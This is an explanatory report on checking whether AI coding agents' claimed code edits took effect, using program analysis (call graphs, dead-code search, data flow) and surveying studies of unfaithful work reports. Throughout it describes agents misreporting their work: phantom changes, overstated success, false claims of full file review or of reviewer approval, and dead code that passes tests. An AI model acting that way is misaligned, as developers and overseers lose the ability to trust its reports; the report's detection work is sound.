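# Using program analysis to check whether an AI coding agent's code changes took effect

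## What it means for a code change to take effect

A coding agent is a language model that edits a software project's files, runs commands and reports back, with little supervision. A developer writes a request in plain language ("the downloads keep timing out, please fix it") and later receives the edited code and a work report, which is a message describing the edits. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) defines a claim as one checkable statement in a work report, such as "I raised the timeout" or "the tests pass". Developers who did not watch the work use these claims to decide what to accept, and an agent that resumes the project in a new session may also rely on them.

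Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled. A claim can be false even when the agent did real work. In one of their cases, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The added calls ran but had no effect, because the routine discarded every piece of SQL (the language of database commands) that began with a comment, and every piece did.

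Program analysis is the use of programs to work out how other programs behave. Compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can run, have relied on it since the early 1960s. The textbook *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) lists questions that a compiler needs answered, including whether execution can reach a given function from the start of the program and whether a variable's value depends on the input. A sceptical reader of an agent's work report wants to know much the same things. But "took effect" is too vague to check until it is defined more precisely.

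### One claim and six ways for it to fail

Here is a short Python program that fetches a page from the network with a 5-second timeout. The library `netlib` is invented and stands for any library that makes network calls.

```python
import sys
import netlib

LIMIT = 5                                  # seconds

def fetch(url):
    timeout = LIMIT
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)

def main():
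    print(fetch(sys.argv[1]))

main()
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program wait longer for slow servers, and the agent reports that "requests now wait 30 seconds". Replacing `timeout = LIMIT` with `timeout = 30` is enough to make this true. The agent could also make the same claim in any of the following cases.

```python
# A: the agent edited nothing

# B: a new function that nothing calls
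def fetch_patiently(url):
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=30)

# C: the old line survives and overwrites the new value
def fetch(url):
    timeout = 30
    timeout = LIMIT
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)

# D: the 30 reaches only a log line
def fetch(url):
    wait = 30
    print("waiting up to", wait, "seconds", file=sys.stderr)
    timeout = LIMIT
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)

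# E: an existing cap cuts the 30 back to 5
def fetch(url):
    timeout = min(30, LIMIT)
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)

# F: this netlib counts in milliseconds, and LIMIT was 5000
def fetch(url):
    timeout = 30
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)
```

Each version fails at a different point between the edit and the promised behavior. These points correspond to six ordered conditions. A change has fully taken effect when it meets all six, and a change that fails one also fails every later one.

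| Rung | What must hold | Case that first fails here | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text of the program changed | A, no edit | 5 s |
| 2 | The changed code can run | B, uncalled function | 5 s |
| 3 | Something uses the value it produces | C, overwritten value | 5 s |
| 4 | That value can influence the promised output | D, log line only | 5 s |
| 5 | The output differs from before | E, capped value | 5 s |
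| 6 | The difference is the promised one | F, wrong unit | 0.03 s |

The capped value in E belongs on its rung rather than the one below because the number in that position can affect the wait. If the agent had written 3 instead of 30, requests would time out after 3 seconds, even though 30 itself makes no difference. When an edit deletes code, there is nothing new to run, so the lower rungs apply to the deleted lines in the old version of the program.

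None of the six is far-fetched. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined the descriptions that agents attach to proposed changes, and their name for descriptions of changes nobody made, as in A, is "phantom changes". Yang and colleagues supply relatives of the rest:

- An agent built a tooltip and imported it into a page, but never placed it on the button where its report said it was. That is close to B.
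- Another raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again. The search page went on passing its own value of 100, so nothing used the new default, much as in C.
- A user wanted one particular card to show an error message. The agent edited a list on the settings page and credited the result to the card. As in D, the change reached an output, though not the promised one.
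- The discarded SQL resembles E: the new calls ran, and the database stayed as it was.
- A report announced a list with "infinite scroll" where the code had a "Load more" button. The page did change, but into something other than the report described, which is the trouble with F.

### Effect on what?

Whether an edit reaches the fourth rung depends on which output the agent promised. The edit in D changes the log, so if the agent had claimed "the program now logs its waiting time", D would be a success, except that the logged number is wrong.

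Koppel and Jackson (2020), in *Demystifying Dependence*, argue that this holds for any statement that one piece of software depends on another. The statement has no definite meaning until someone specifies the property of interest, the kind of behaviour under consideration and the changes to allow. They compare two functions that both return the largest number in a list. One looks through the list once, while the other shuffles a copy at random until it happens to be in order, then takes the last item. The two are the same function if behaviour includes only returned values, but very different if it also includes running time. Similarly, if a server answers within a second, `fetch` returns the same page whether the timeout is 5 or 30, so a check that looks only at the returned page will find no effect in a correct edit. For the running example, the output has to be how long a request will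 wait for a server that does not answer. This choice of output comes from the claim, and nothing in the source code singles it out.

The ladder closely resembles a model in software testing theory of when a fault in a program becomes visible. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) estimates three probabilities for a section of code: that it executes, that it affects the program's data, and that the affected data changes the output. Later work turned these into conditions and added that the test must check the part of the output that went wrong, a step that *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits to Li and Offutt. The four conditions are usually called reachability, infection, propagation and revealability.

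Mirian-Hosseinabadi (2024), in *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing*, works out the conditions for small programs with one deliberately altered line. One program decides whether a number X is even, and begins by flipping the sign of X if X is negative. The altered version sets X to 0 instead. The altered line runs only when X is negative, and it always stores a wrong value, because the flipped value is never 0. But the program's answer is wrong only when X is also odd. Given −4, the original tests 4 and the altered version tests 0, and both are even. Given −3, the original correctly answers "odd" and the altered version answers "even". A tester who tried only positive numbers and negative even numbers would conclude that the change did nothing.

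A second program finds the smaller of A and B. The original version stores A in `minVal` and then checks whether B is less than A, while the altered version checks whether B is less than `minVal`. Because `minVal` equals A at that point, the condition for infection contradicts itself, and no input can make the two versions behave differently. The proof required some algebra but no test runs.

Testing theory does not cover the highest level, where the new behaviour must differ from the old in the way described by the report's claim, because it only compares the changed program with the original.

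### Reading the program and running it

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what happens, and its most familiar form is ordinary testing. Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* explains that a static analysis reasons about all inputs at once, using a simplified model of the program to keep the task manageable. As a result, it often reports something true but imprecise. For example, it might report only that a function returns a non-negative number when the function returns the absolute value of its argument. A dynamic analysis observes exact values without a simplified model, but its findings may not hold for the next run. Ernst notes that if the inputs are badly chosen, the findings describe the test suite more than the program.

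Static analysis relies heavily on two diagrams. A control-flow graph has one node per statement, with arrows showing the orders in which the statements can run. For `fetch` in case C, it is a single chain from `timeout = 30` to `timeout = LIMIT` to the `return` line, so the second assignment always overwrites the 30 before the network call. A call graph has one node per function, with an arrow wherever one function can call another. In case B, arrows lead from `main` to `fetch` and from `fetch` to `netlib.get`. The new function `fetch_patiently` also has an arrow to `netlib.get`, but no arrow leads to it from `main`, the program's entry point (a place where execution can start), or from any other function.

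Both diagrams include behaviours that will not happen. For example, the control-flow graph has an arrow into each branch of an `if`, whether or not the condition can ever be true. Over-approximation means counting every behaviour that might occur, even if that includes some that cannot. Analyses over-approximate because they cannot, in general, compute exactly which behaviours are possible.

### Why no method decides every case

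In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem on yes-or-no questions about what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. Rice's theorem states that if the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

The reason is easiest to see in a special case. Møller and Schwartzbach show that a perfect detector of constant variables would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever stops, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in general in 1937. The argument carries over to the timeout with little change. Suppose an agent makes this edit:

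```python
def fetch(url):
    timeout = LIMIT
    if stops_within(computation, steps=len(url)):
        timeout = 30
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)
```

The function `stops_within` simulates a fixed computation for as many steps as the address has characters and returns whether the computation has stopped by then. The simulation always finishes. If the computation would stop after, say, 400 steps, then an address of 400 characters or more gets a 30-second wait, and the edit has an effect. If the computation would run forever, no address is long enough to get that wait, and the edit is inert, meaning that it is in the code but doesn't change the behaviour it was said to change. A perfect checker of edits could therefore determine whether any given computation stops. No program can do this, so no perfect checker exists. The same argument applies to the second rung as well as the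 fifth, because the line `timeout = 30` can run only if the computation stops.

Nobody writes timeouts like this, but ordinary arithmetic can make it nearly as hard to tell whether an edit can take effect. Møller and Schwartzbach give a program that takes three numbers and prints whether x³ + y³ + z³ equals 42. Suppose the new timeout applied only when the user supplied three integers that met this condition. The edit could then take effect only if such integers existed, a question that was open from 1954 until 2019, when more than a million hours of computing showed that they do.

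The theorem doesn't apply to the bottom rung, because whether the text changed is not a question about behaviour. Comparing two files always settles case A. The theorem also doesn't imply that B, C or E are hard. It rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but a method can avoid this limit by sometimes answering "maybe". Lecture notes also titled *Static Program Analysis*, drawn from those of the computer scientist Tom Reps, call this a one-sided answer, meaning that one of the two verdicts is definite and the other leaves the matter open. A tool that always answers "maybe" is useless even though it is never wrong, so the aim is to give the definite answer as often as possible.

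### What refutes a claim and what confirms it

An analysis is sound if it overlooks no possible behaviour of the kind it models. A sound analysis can look for a path from a change to the promised output, meaning a chain in which the changed line can run, something uses its value, something else uses that result, and so on to the network call. The analysis over-approximates, so its paths include every real influence and some false ones. If it finds no path, the change cannot influence the output on any input, and the claim that the change took effect is false. If it finds a path, the claim may still be false. In E, for example, a path runs from the 30 through `min` to the call.

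An analysis that tracks constants would do better with E, because it can compute that `min(30, 5)` is 5 and report that the wait has not changed. But if the program reads `LIMIT` from a settings file, the analysis can't determine its value. It has to allow for a limit of 60, so it reports the path again. The lecture notes give a simpler example, x + (−x), which is always zero. An analysis that tracks only signs treats this as a positive number plus a negative one, so it can't conclude anything about the sum.

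Running the program, by contrast, can show that a change has an effect, but a single run can't show that it has none. For example, we can run the old and new versions against a server that never answers, hold everything else fixed, and measure how long each waits before giving up. If one gives up after 5 seconds and the other after 30, the change has an effect. If both give up after 5, the change made no difference in this run, but it might with another address, setting or branch.

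Three sets make the relation exact. Let I be the edits that alter the promised output on at least one possible run, P the edits from which a sound analysis finds a path to that output, and D the edits for which someone has observed a difference. Then

$$D \subseteq I \subseteq P.$$

Finding that an edit is outside P refutes the claim that it took effect, because the edit must then be outside I, while finding it inside D confirms the claim, because everything in D is also in I. The two methods together cannot decide about an edit that is in P but not in D, and E always remains in that group if the analysis does not track constants. The wrong unit in F is in all three sets. Its path is real and its difference is measurable, so neither result counts against it. The `fetch` function in F has exactly the same text as the one in the edit that works. The claim about F is false because of the library's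 unit of time, and a check can detect this only by comparing the measured wait with the promised 30 seconds.

The size of the gap between D and I is partly an empirical question. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took patches by 18 models that had solved their tasks, undid the edits one block at a time and reran each task's tests. For 3,987 blocks, the tests still passed with the edit undone. They then had a language model write extra calls aimed at the edited code, and ran these on 3,559 of the blocks. For 89% of those, the calls revealed a change in behaviour that the tests had missed, such as a new error on a nearby input. Goel and colleagues class the other 11% as inert guards or duplicate checks, though a finite number of calls cannot prove that these edits have no effect.

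### Alarms, false alarms and misses

An alarm is a check's verdict that a change in a work report is missing or inert. The check can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm about a change that did take effect, and a miss is a missing or inert change that the check passes. For example, flagging the working edit `timeout = 30` is a false alarm, and passing the overwritten value in C is a miss.

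Under these definitions, the errors a check makes depend on its method. A check that raises an alarm only when a sound analysis finds no path produces no false alarms, but it misses inert edits that do have a path (those in P but not in I, such as E). A check that raises an alarm whenever a run shows no difference catches every inert edit, but it also flags edits whose effect didn't appear in that run (those in I but not in D). In practice, analysers give up some soundness for speed and precision, so even a "no path" verdict is sometimes wrong.

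Over-approximation can make a check for inert changes miss some of them, because the check raises an alarm only when it finds no path, and the analysis may find paths that no real execution follows. Readers who know static analysis from bug-finding tools will expect false alarms instead. Those tools have a reputation for false alarms because they also over-approximate, but raise an alarm when they find a path to something bad. Møller and Schwartzbach warn of a related confusion over the word "sound", which usually means that a verification tool misses no errors, but that a testing tool reports only genuine ones.

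The edit in F, which uses the wrong unit, fits neither column because it is present and has an effect: it cut the wait from 5 seconds to 0.03. A check for inert changes is therefore right not to flag it, even though the user asked the program to wait longer for slow servers and it now stops waiting almost at once.

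## How often coding agents' reports of their changes are wrong

Published rates range from about 2% to about 80%, mostly because the studies count different things. A session, which is one conversation between a developer and an agent, can contain several work reports, and each report can contain many claims. Agents can also deliver their work as a pull request, a set of changes with a written description, which a project's maintainers accept or reject.

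### Pull requests: the description against the code

Gong and colleagues took 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents (GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin) from well-known public projects. That is too many to read, so they computed a score from three signals, each between 0 and 1:

- $s_s$, whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code;
- $s_f$, whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files that changed;
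- $s_t$, whether its wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix.

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

A pull request counts as highly inconsistent if it scores below 0.61. With these weights, a description that completely fails the file check but passes the other two scores 0.6, so it counts. A description that fails only the length check or the wording check scores 0.7, so it doesn't. By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

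Two of the researchers also read 600 pull requests and judged whether each description was misaligned. Against their judgement, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong and it missed almost half of the misaligned descriptions. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 600 pull requests were misaligned, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19.

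If the same precision and recall held for the full set, about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 = 550 pull requests (2.4%) would have misaligned descriptions. Even that may be too low, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover every range of scores, which probably overrepresented low-scoring pull requests. Misaligned descriptions with high scores would then be rarer in the sample than in the full set, and the real recall would be below 0.548.

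The score also doesn't depend on what the code does. Suppose an agent submits the overwritten timeout (case C) with the description "requests now wait 30 seconds". The description and the edit are both short, and the description mentions no file that the agent left unchanged and reads like a bug fix, so it could get full marks. The 1.7% therefore leaves out most inert changes whose descriptions look right.

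Gong and colleagues sorted by hand 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that nobody had made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder text. The 45.4% is a share of inconsistent pull requests, many of which the researchers picked because the score had flagged them, so it isn't the rate for pull requests in general. Some descriptions of unmade changes may be very easy to catch, since the paper's first tip for reviewers is to check that the set of changes isn't empty.

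Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, though this doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

### Reports: the claims against the agent's records

Yang and colleagues got their 37% figure by having people read reports, not by computing a score. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions with command-line agents, and took one work report from each where they could, which gave them 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and a second checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them. The lack of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

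At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

The error rate is lower per claim than per report. Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector, their language-model checker, on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Its published precision and recall imply that about 484 of those claims, roughly a fifth, were unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, unfaithful claims scattered at random would have appeared in about seven in ten reports, but they appeared in fewer than four in ten, so they tend to cluster in the same reports.

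The 37.24% and 1.7% figures measure different things. The first includes any report with at least one false claim, even if the rest of the report is true. The second includes only pull requests whose descriptions as a whole fit the changes badly, and Gong and colleagues counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned. Yang and colleagues could also see the commands the agent had run and their output, so they could catch a false statement about a test or a deployment, whereas the pull request score is based only on the description, the task label and some features of the changes.

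The two methods can give very different results, as in the case of the missing database tables. The agent had added the calls it described, so comparing its report with the edited files would reveal no error.

The 37.24% figure comes from SWE-chat, which covers developers who chose to log their sessions in public projects, mostly early adopters. When Yang and colleagues could not settle a claim, they did not count it as unfaithful but kept the report in the total, so the share of unfaithful reports in their sample could be higher than 37.24%. They present the figure as a description of the 435 reports and make no estimate for agents in general.

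### Sessions: the errors that developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including all of SWE-chat. They looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They used GPT-5.4 to pick out 29,896 candidates and then, in a second pass, to remove almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

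In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work. One developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, equal to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each episode had occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would have been affected. This is well below 37%, as expected, because the method counts a false claim only when a developer notices it and says so in the conversation.

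Tang and colleagues also found that between February 2025 and April 2026, the total number of problems per developer message fell, while the share that involved misreporting grew. These trends have opposite effects on the rate of false reports, so they don't show whether it rose or fell.

The rate is much lower when only severe cases are counted. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions and puts severe cases of misrepresented success at around 2%. Examples include agents falsely claiming that a code-review agent had approved their work.

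To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' examples of misreporting. They kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error. They were able to classify 339 claims, which are separate from the 435 sampled reports.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | A plugin "should start normally", after a test with a stand-in for the real program; it hung |
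| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component named as the cause of silence, with nothing to single it out |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on" a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent said work was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the promised behaviour failed under a condition the promise covered. In the other 56, the agent treated a real edit or a passing check as proof of some further result, as with the plugin.

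These proportions probably overrepresent errors that users can notice. Users will complain when a plugin hangs, but they can easily miss a wrong count in a long summary. The 69.3% is a share of the errors that a user caught and an agent admitted, so the proportions among all false claims may be different.

### Completion claims under controlled conditions

In a benchmark, researchers can keep the complete record and don't need to rely on complaints to find wrong reports. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new AI agents, add features to existing ones, or tune them to score higher. They compared the final reports with the log, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agent had received while working. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building new agents and 3 of 19 on tuning.

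All nine false reports were among the 40 in which agents claimed completion. In the other 21, agents admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. The standard was lenient, because a report did not count as false just because the delivered work later failed the hidden test cases. In four of the six reports on new agents, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

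In one tuning task, GPT-5.5 reported several improvements to a file that handles input and output, but in the version the benchmark kept, that file was byte-for-byte identical to the original. GPT-5.5 had made the improvements in a later revision, which the benchmark discarded because an earlier one had scored higher.

The highest rates come from a study of agents' reports about what they had read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, in which agents review a set of files and report on what they covered. The tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The study counted a file as touched if the agent received, through any tool, at least one line found only in that file.

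In 774 of 1,140 runs with twelve models (67.9%), agents left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, a combined 80.4% of incomplete reviews. Agents made explicit false claims in 35.9% of all runs.

Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, while runs that touched every file missed 32.4%. The researchers designed the tasks to make a thorough review difficult, with large collections and scattered evidence, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore probably overstate the problem for small reviews.

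### Which of these failures code analysis could see

Many false claims leave evidence in the code, though a false claim to have opened a file does not. The table sorts the failures by where the evidence lies, a grouping made for this report and not used in any of the studies. Labels such as r6748 are Yang and colleagues' case numbers.

| What went wrong | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
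| The reported edit is missing | "Phantom changes" in pull requests | The code, old and new |
| Nothing uses the new code | A tooltip never placed on its button (r7024) | The code |
| Something bypasses the new value | A search page that sends its own limit (r7419) | The code |
| The edit misses part of the job | A form updated, the page's own controls left alone (r7420) | The code, once someone names the intended output |
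| A count is wrong | 14 to-do items instead of 10 | A directory listing |
| The work went to the wrong place | A push to the wrong branch (r6748) | Version-control records |
| The old version is still running | A "healthy" service without the fix (r4587) | Deployment records |
| The agent never read a file | Incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench | The agent's log |

In r6748, a user wanted an agent to update a contributor's pull request, which had conflicts with the main project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's fork (a personal copy of the project), and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main project. The pull request page still showed conflicts, so the user came back. The agent then tried another push to the wrong place before it found the fork and pushed the same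 merged code there.

In r4587, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result showed an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

An analysis of the agent's working copy would correctly find no problem with the code in either case, but the agent's claims were about where the code had been sent and which version was running. Checking them requires looking up which version the pull request points to or which one the server has loaded.

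Yang and colleagues' categories don't separate errors that are visible in code from those that aren't. The push to the wrong branch and the half-updated page both count as overstated success, though only the second is visible in code. The missing tooltip, which is also visible in code, counts as a misreported observation. Wrong quantities, misreported check results, wrong sources, wrong versions and unsupported causes account for 72 of the labels Yang and colleagues gave their 339 claims. Program analysis could do little about most of these, so it could check at most about four fifths of the claims. The real share must be smaller, because the remainder includes r6748, which program analysis couldn't check either.

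No published study appears to have directly measured what share of the changes that agents report are inert. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu classed as inert 11% of the edits that tests had failed to detect, but they didn't compare those edits with any report. In AgentSWE, 33 attempts to add features to an existing product led to a delivery. In 28 of these, some new capability was missing, never called or only partly implemented, so the count isn't limited to inert code. In one delivery, the new code made 53 calls to the product it was meant to extend, and the product rejected all of them.

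*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) comes closest to a direct count, though for a single task. In 18 runs, two agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. In 12 of them, the agents could use a suite of 222 tests that operated a demonstration app. Ma and colleagues then checked whether the app relied on the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and moving around the table.

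Of the 48 library parts in those 12 runs, 12 were dead, meaning the library had code for the function but the app never called it and used its own copy instead. Another 8 were missing from the library. In the 6 runs without the tests, the libraries were incomplete but had no dead parts. To confirm that the 12 parts were dead, the researchers disabled each one and reran the relevant tests, and the scores did not change. One agent had passed all 222 tests and reported a complete library with services for selection, sorting and sizing, but all three services were dead.

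## Dead-code detection: can the changed code run at all?

The 12 dead library parts that Ma and colleagues found contained working code that the app never called. Programmers also use the term "dead code" more loosely, for three different faults:

- a statement that no path reaches, such as a line placed after a `return`;
- a definition that nothing refers to, such as `fetch_patiently` in case B;
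- an assignment whose value nothing uses, such as the overwritten 30 in case C.

The overwritten assignment does run, and finding it takes data-flow analysis. Unreachable statements and unreferenced definitions never run, so they fail on the second rung of the ladder. Searching the program's call graph and control-flow graphs can find both.

### The search, step by step

1. List the changed lines by comparing the new version with the old one. If there are none, raise an alarm and stop.
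2. Choose the entry points.
3. Build the call graph.
4. Put the entry points on a list. Take a function off the list, mark it as reached, and add every function it can call that has no mark yet. Repeat until the list is empty.
5. In each reached function, start at the first statement, follow the arrows of the control-flow graph and mark every statement along the way.
6. Look up the changed lines among the marked statements. A changed line without a mark cannot run.

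If C is the set of changed lines, R the set of reached functions and S(f) the set of statements marked in function f, the whole edit is dead when

$$C \cap \bigcup_{f \in R} S(f) = \varnothing.$$

Listing every unmarked line is better than reporting only this extreme case, because an edit may have ten lines that run and one that doesn't, and the agent's claim may depend on that one. Careful implementations also merge steps 4 and 5, so that a call after a `return` doesn't make its target count as live. Both searches are fast, but choosing the entry points and building the call graph are hard.

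In case B, the search starts at the top level of the file, because Python runs those lines in order when the program starts. The last line calls `main`, but no chain of calls from there reaches `fetch_patiently`. The agent added two lines, the `def` line of `fetch_patiently` and the `return` line below it. The search does not mark the `return` line, so the check raises an alarm. Python does execute the `def` line at startup, to create the function and name it. If that counted as running, every uncalled function would pass, so the check should count only the body of a new function.

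Case A stops at step 1. A plain diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions, is empty, so no graph is needed. A coarser comparison can reveal when an agent edited some text but didn't make the change it promised. *Rasoi* (2026) introduces a tool that shows an agent's changes as a diagram of the program's parts. One participant in its study had asked an agent to split a web app into modules. The diagram showed no new or deleted parts, so the participant was sceptical even before running the app and finding that the modularisation had broken.

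Cases C to F all pass. Each edit is inside `fetch`, which the search reaches, and `fetch` has no branches or early exits, so every line gets a mark. The problems in these cases occur after the new line has run.

The check can also miss code that is dead. If `LIMIT` is 5 and the agent puts `timeout = 30` under `if LIMIT > 60:`, the new line never runs, but the search still follows the arrow into the branch. Extra rules can remove some of these arrows. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes one such rule from SCARF, the company's system for deleting dead code. A branch is dead if it runs only when an object belongs to the class `PhotoRenderer` and no code ever creates such an object.

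### An import is not a use

Checking whether anything refers to a definition by name takes less computation because it doesn't require the graphs. Microsoft's *Verification-driven tooling prompts for fast-moving codebases* (2026) describes a project that combined four such tools. Vulture finds Python definitions that nothing refers to, knip follows imports and exports to find unused JavaScript modules, and ruff and biome find unused imports. Together they still missed unused private class members because none of them inferred objects' types.

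A definition can be referenced and still go unused. In case r7024 from Yang and colleagues, the agent's report listed "7 locations updated", including a button in the `ProjectTrendChart` component. For that button, the agent had imported the shared tooltip and added some explanatory metadata. A search for uses of the tooltip there found only the import, and the tooltip was missing from the button.

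A check for unreferenced definitions would not flag the tooltip, because an import counts as a reference. The reachability search would not flag the import line, because it runs when the app loads the file. If any of the other six locations displays the tooltip, the tooltip isn't dead code. But the agent claimed that this particular chart displays it. To test that claim, the check has to look for an arrow from the chart's display code to the tooltip, and there isn't one. A warning about an unused import in the chart's file would have pointed to the same fault.

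### How a call graph gets its arrows

In the running example, every call names its target, so drawing the arrows is easy. It becomes harder when a program passes functions around as values:

```python
def run(action, url):
    print(action(url))

run(fetch_patiently, sys.argv[1])
```

Here `fetch_patiently` runs, although the text `fetch_patiently(...)` appears only in its definition. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that finds such calls in two steps. The tool first records which functions each name can stand for, treating each argument as an assignment to the parameter that receives it, and repeats this until it finds no new matches. In this case, `action` can stand for `fetch_patiently`. The tool then goes through the calls and draws an arrow to every function that the called name can stand for, ignoring loops and conditions.

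Salis and colleagues compared PyCG's results with call graphs they had drawn by hand for real Python packages. About 99.2% of PyCG's arrows were correct (its precision), but it found only about 69.9% of the arrows it should have (its recall). In a check of an agent's edits, a missing arrow can cause a false alarm by making working code look dead. The check can also miss dead code if an incorrect arrow makes it look alive.

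Calls on objects raise a further problem, known as dynamic dispatch. If a program calls `client.get(url)` and several classes define their own `get`, the one that runs depends on which kind of object `client` is at that moment. Three common strategies for Java deal with this differently:

- Class-hierarchy analysis draws an arrow to the `get` of every class that the declared type of `client` allows.
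- Rapid type analysis keeps only the classes for which the program creates objects.
- Control-flow analysis, in the simple form called 0-CFA, keeps only those whose objects could end up in that variable.

Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024), in *Total Recall?*, compared the three on four Java programs. They gave each program a fixed entry point, ran it on many inputs and recorded the methods that ran. They collected inputs from public test files, added more by hand, and then used a fuzzer, a tool that mutates inputs at random and keeps those that reach new code. These are the results for Batik, a toolkit for vector images, including the Java library code it uses:

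| Strategy | Framework | Methods in the graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy | OPAL | 194,100 | 7.3% | 97.6% |
| Rapid type | WALA | 127,300 | 10.5% | 92.8% |
| Rapid type | OPAL | 22,800 | 40.1% | 63.4% |
| 0-CFA | OPAL | 20,200 | 44.6% | 62.3% |
| 0-CFA | Doop | 19,300 | 48.8% | 65.4% |

The figures imply that about 14,500 methods ran. The crudest graph contains nearly all of them, plus about 180,000 others. A check based on it would rarely report a working edit as dead, but it would miss many dead methods that share a name with a live one. It would still catch a plain uncalled function like the one in B. The 0-CFA graphs leave out more than a third of the methods that ran, so a check based on them would wrongly report any edit to those methods as dead.

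The precision figures are lower bounds, because the recorded runs covered only 27% of Batik's branches, and some of the methods that didn't run could run on other inputs. Helm and colleagues also derive limits for recall. If r is the recall measured against the recorded runs and c is the share of all possible calls that those runs covered, then

$$r\,c \;\le\; \text{true recall} \;\le\; 1 - (1 - r)\,c.$$

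If r is 90% and c is 80%, for example, the true recall is between 72% and 92%. But nobody can measure c directly.

### Where arrows go missing

Most missing arrows come from calls whose target does not appear at the place of the call.

| Mechanism | What leads to the code |
|---|---|
| Reflection | A string with the name of a class or function, which the program looks up as it runs |
| Framework route | A table that ties web addresses to functions |
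| Dependency injection | A setting that tells a framework which class to create |
| Plugin | A registry of names, or a caller in somebody else's project |

One such call can make a graph miss the entire core of a library. Programs use Xerces, a library for reading XML files, through standard Java functions that create a Xerces object from a class name stored in a system setting. Helm and colleagues tried eight combinations of strategy and framework on Xerces, and four of them found no reachable methods in the library's core. A check that used any of those four graphs would wrongly report every edit to the core as unreachable. This failure is easy to notice, because the graph is empty even though the program obviously works.

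Smaller gaps are more typical. For *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) recorded which methods ran when 31 Java programs went through their own tests and automatically generated ones, then looked for those methods in static call graphs. Median recall was 88.4%, so the graph for the median program lacked about one in nine of the methods that ran. Support for reflection and similar features raised the median to 93.5% but made the analysis much slower. The main causes of the gaps were objects that come from native code (code outside Java) and calls that Java's runtime system makes by itself. Calls made through reflection mattered less. The count includes methods of Java's own library, which agents seldom edit, so one in nine doesn't predict the rate of false alarms about agents' changes. Helm and colleagues also object to using tests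 as a baseline, because tests can start in places that no user of the program ever reaches.

Recall can be much lower when a framework calls the program's code, as Android does when somebody taps a button in an app. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) compares 13 static tools with recorded runs of 1,000 apps, and on average the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. The more precise call graphs tended to omit more methods.

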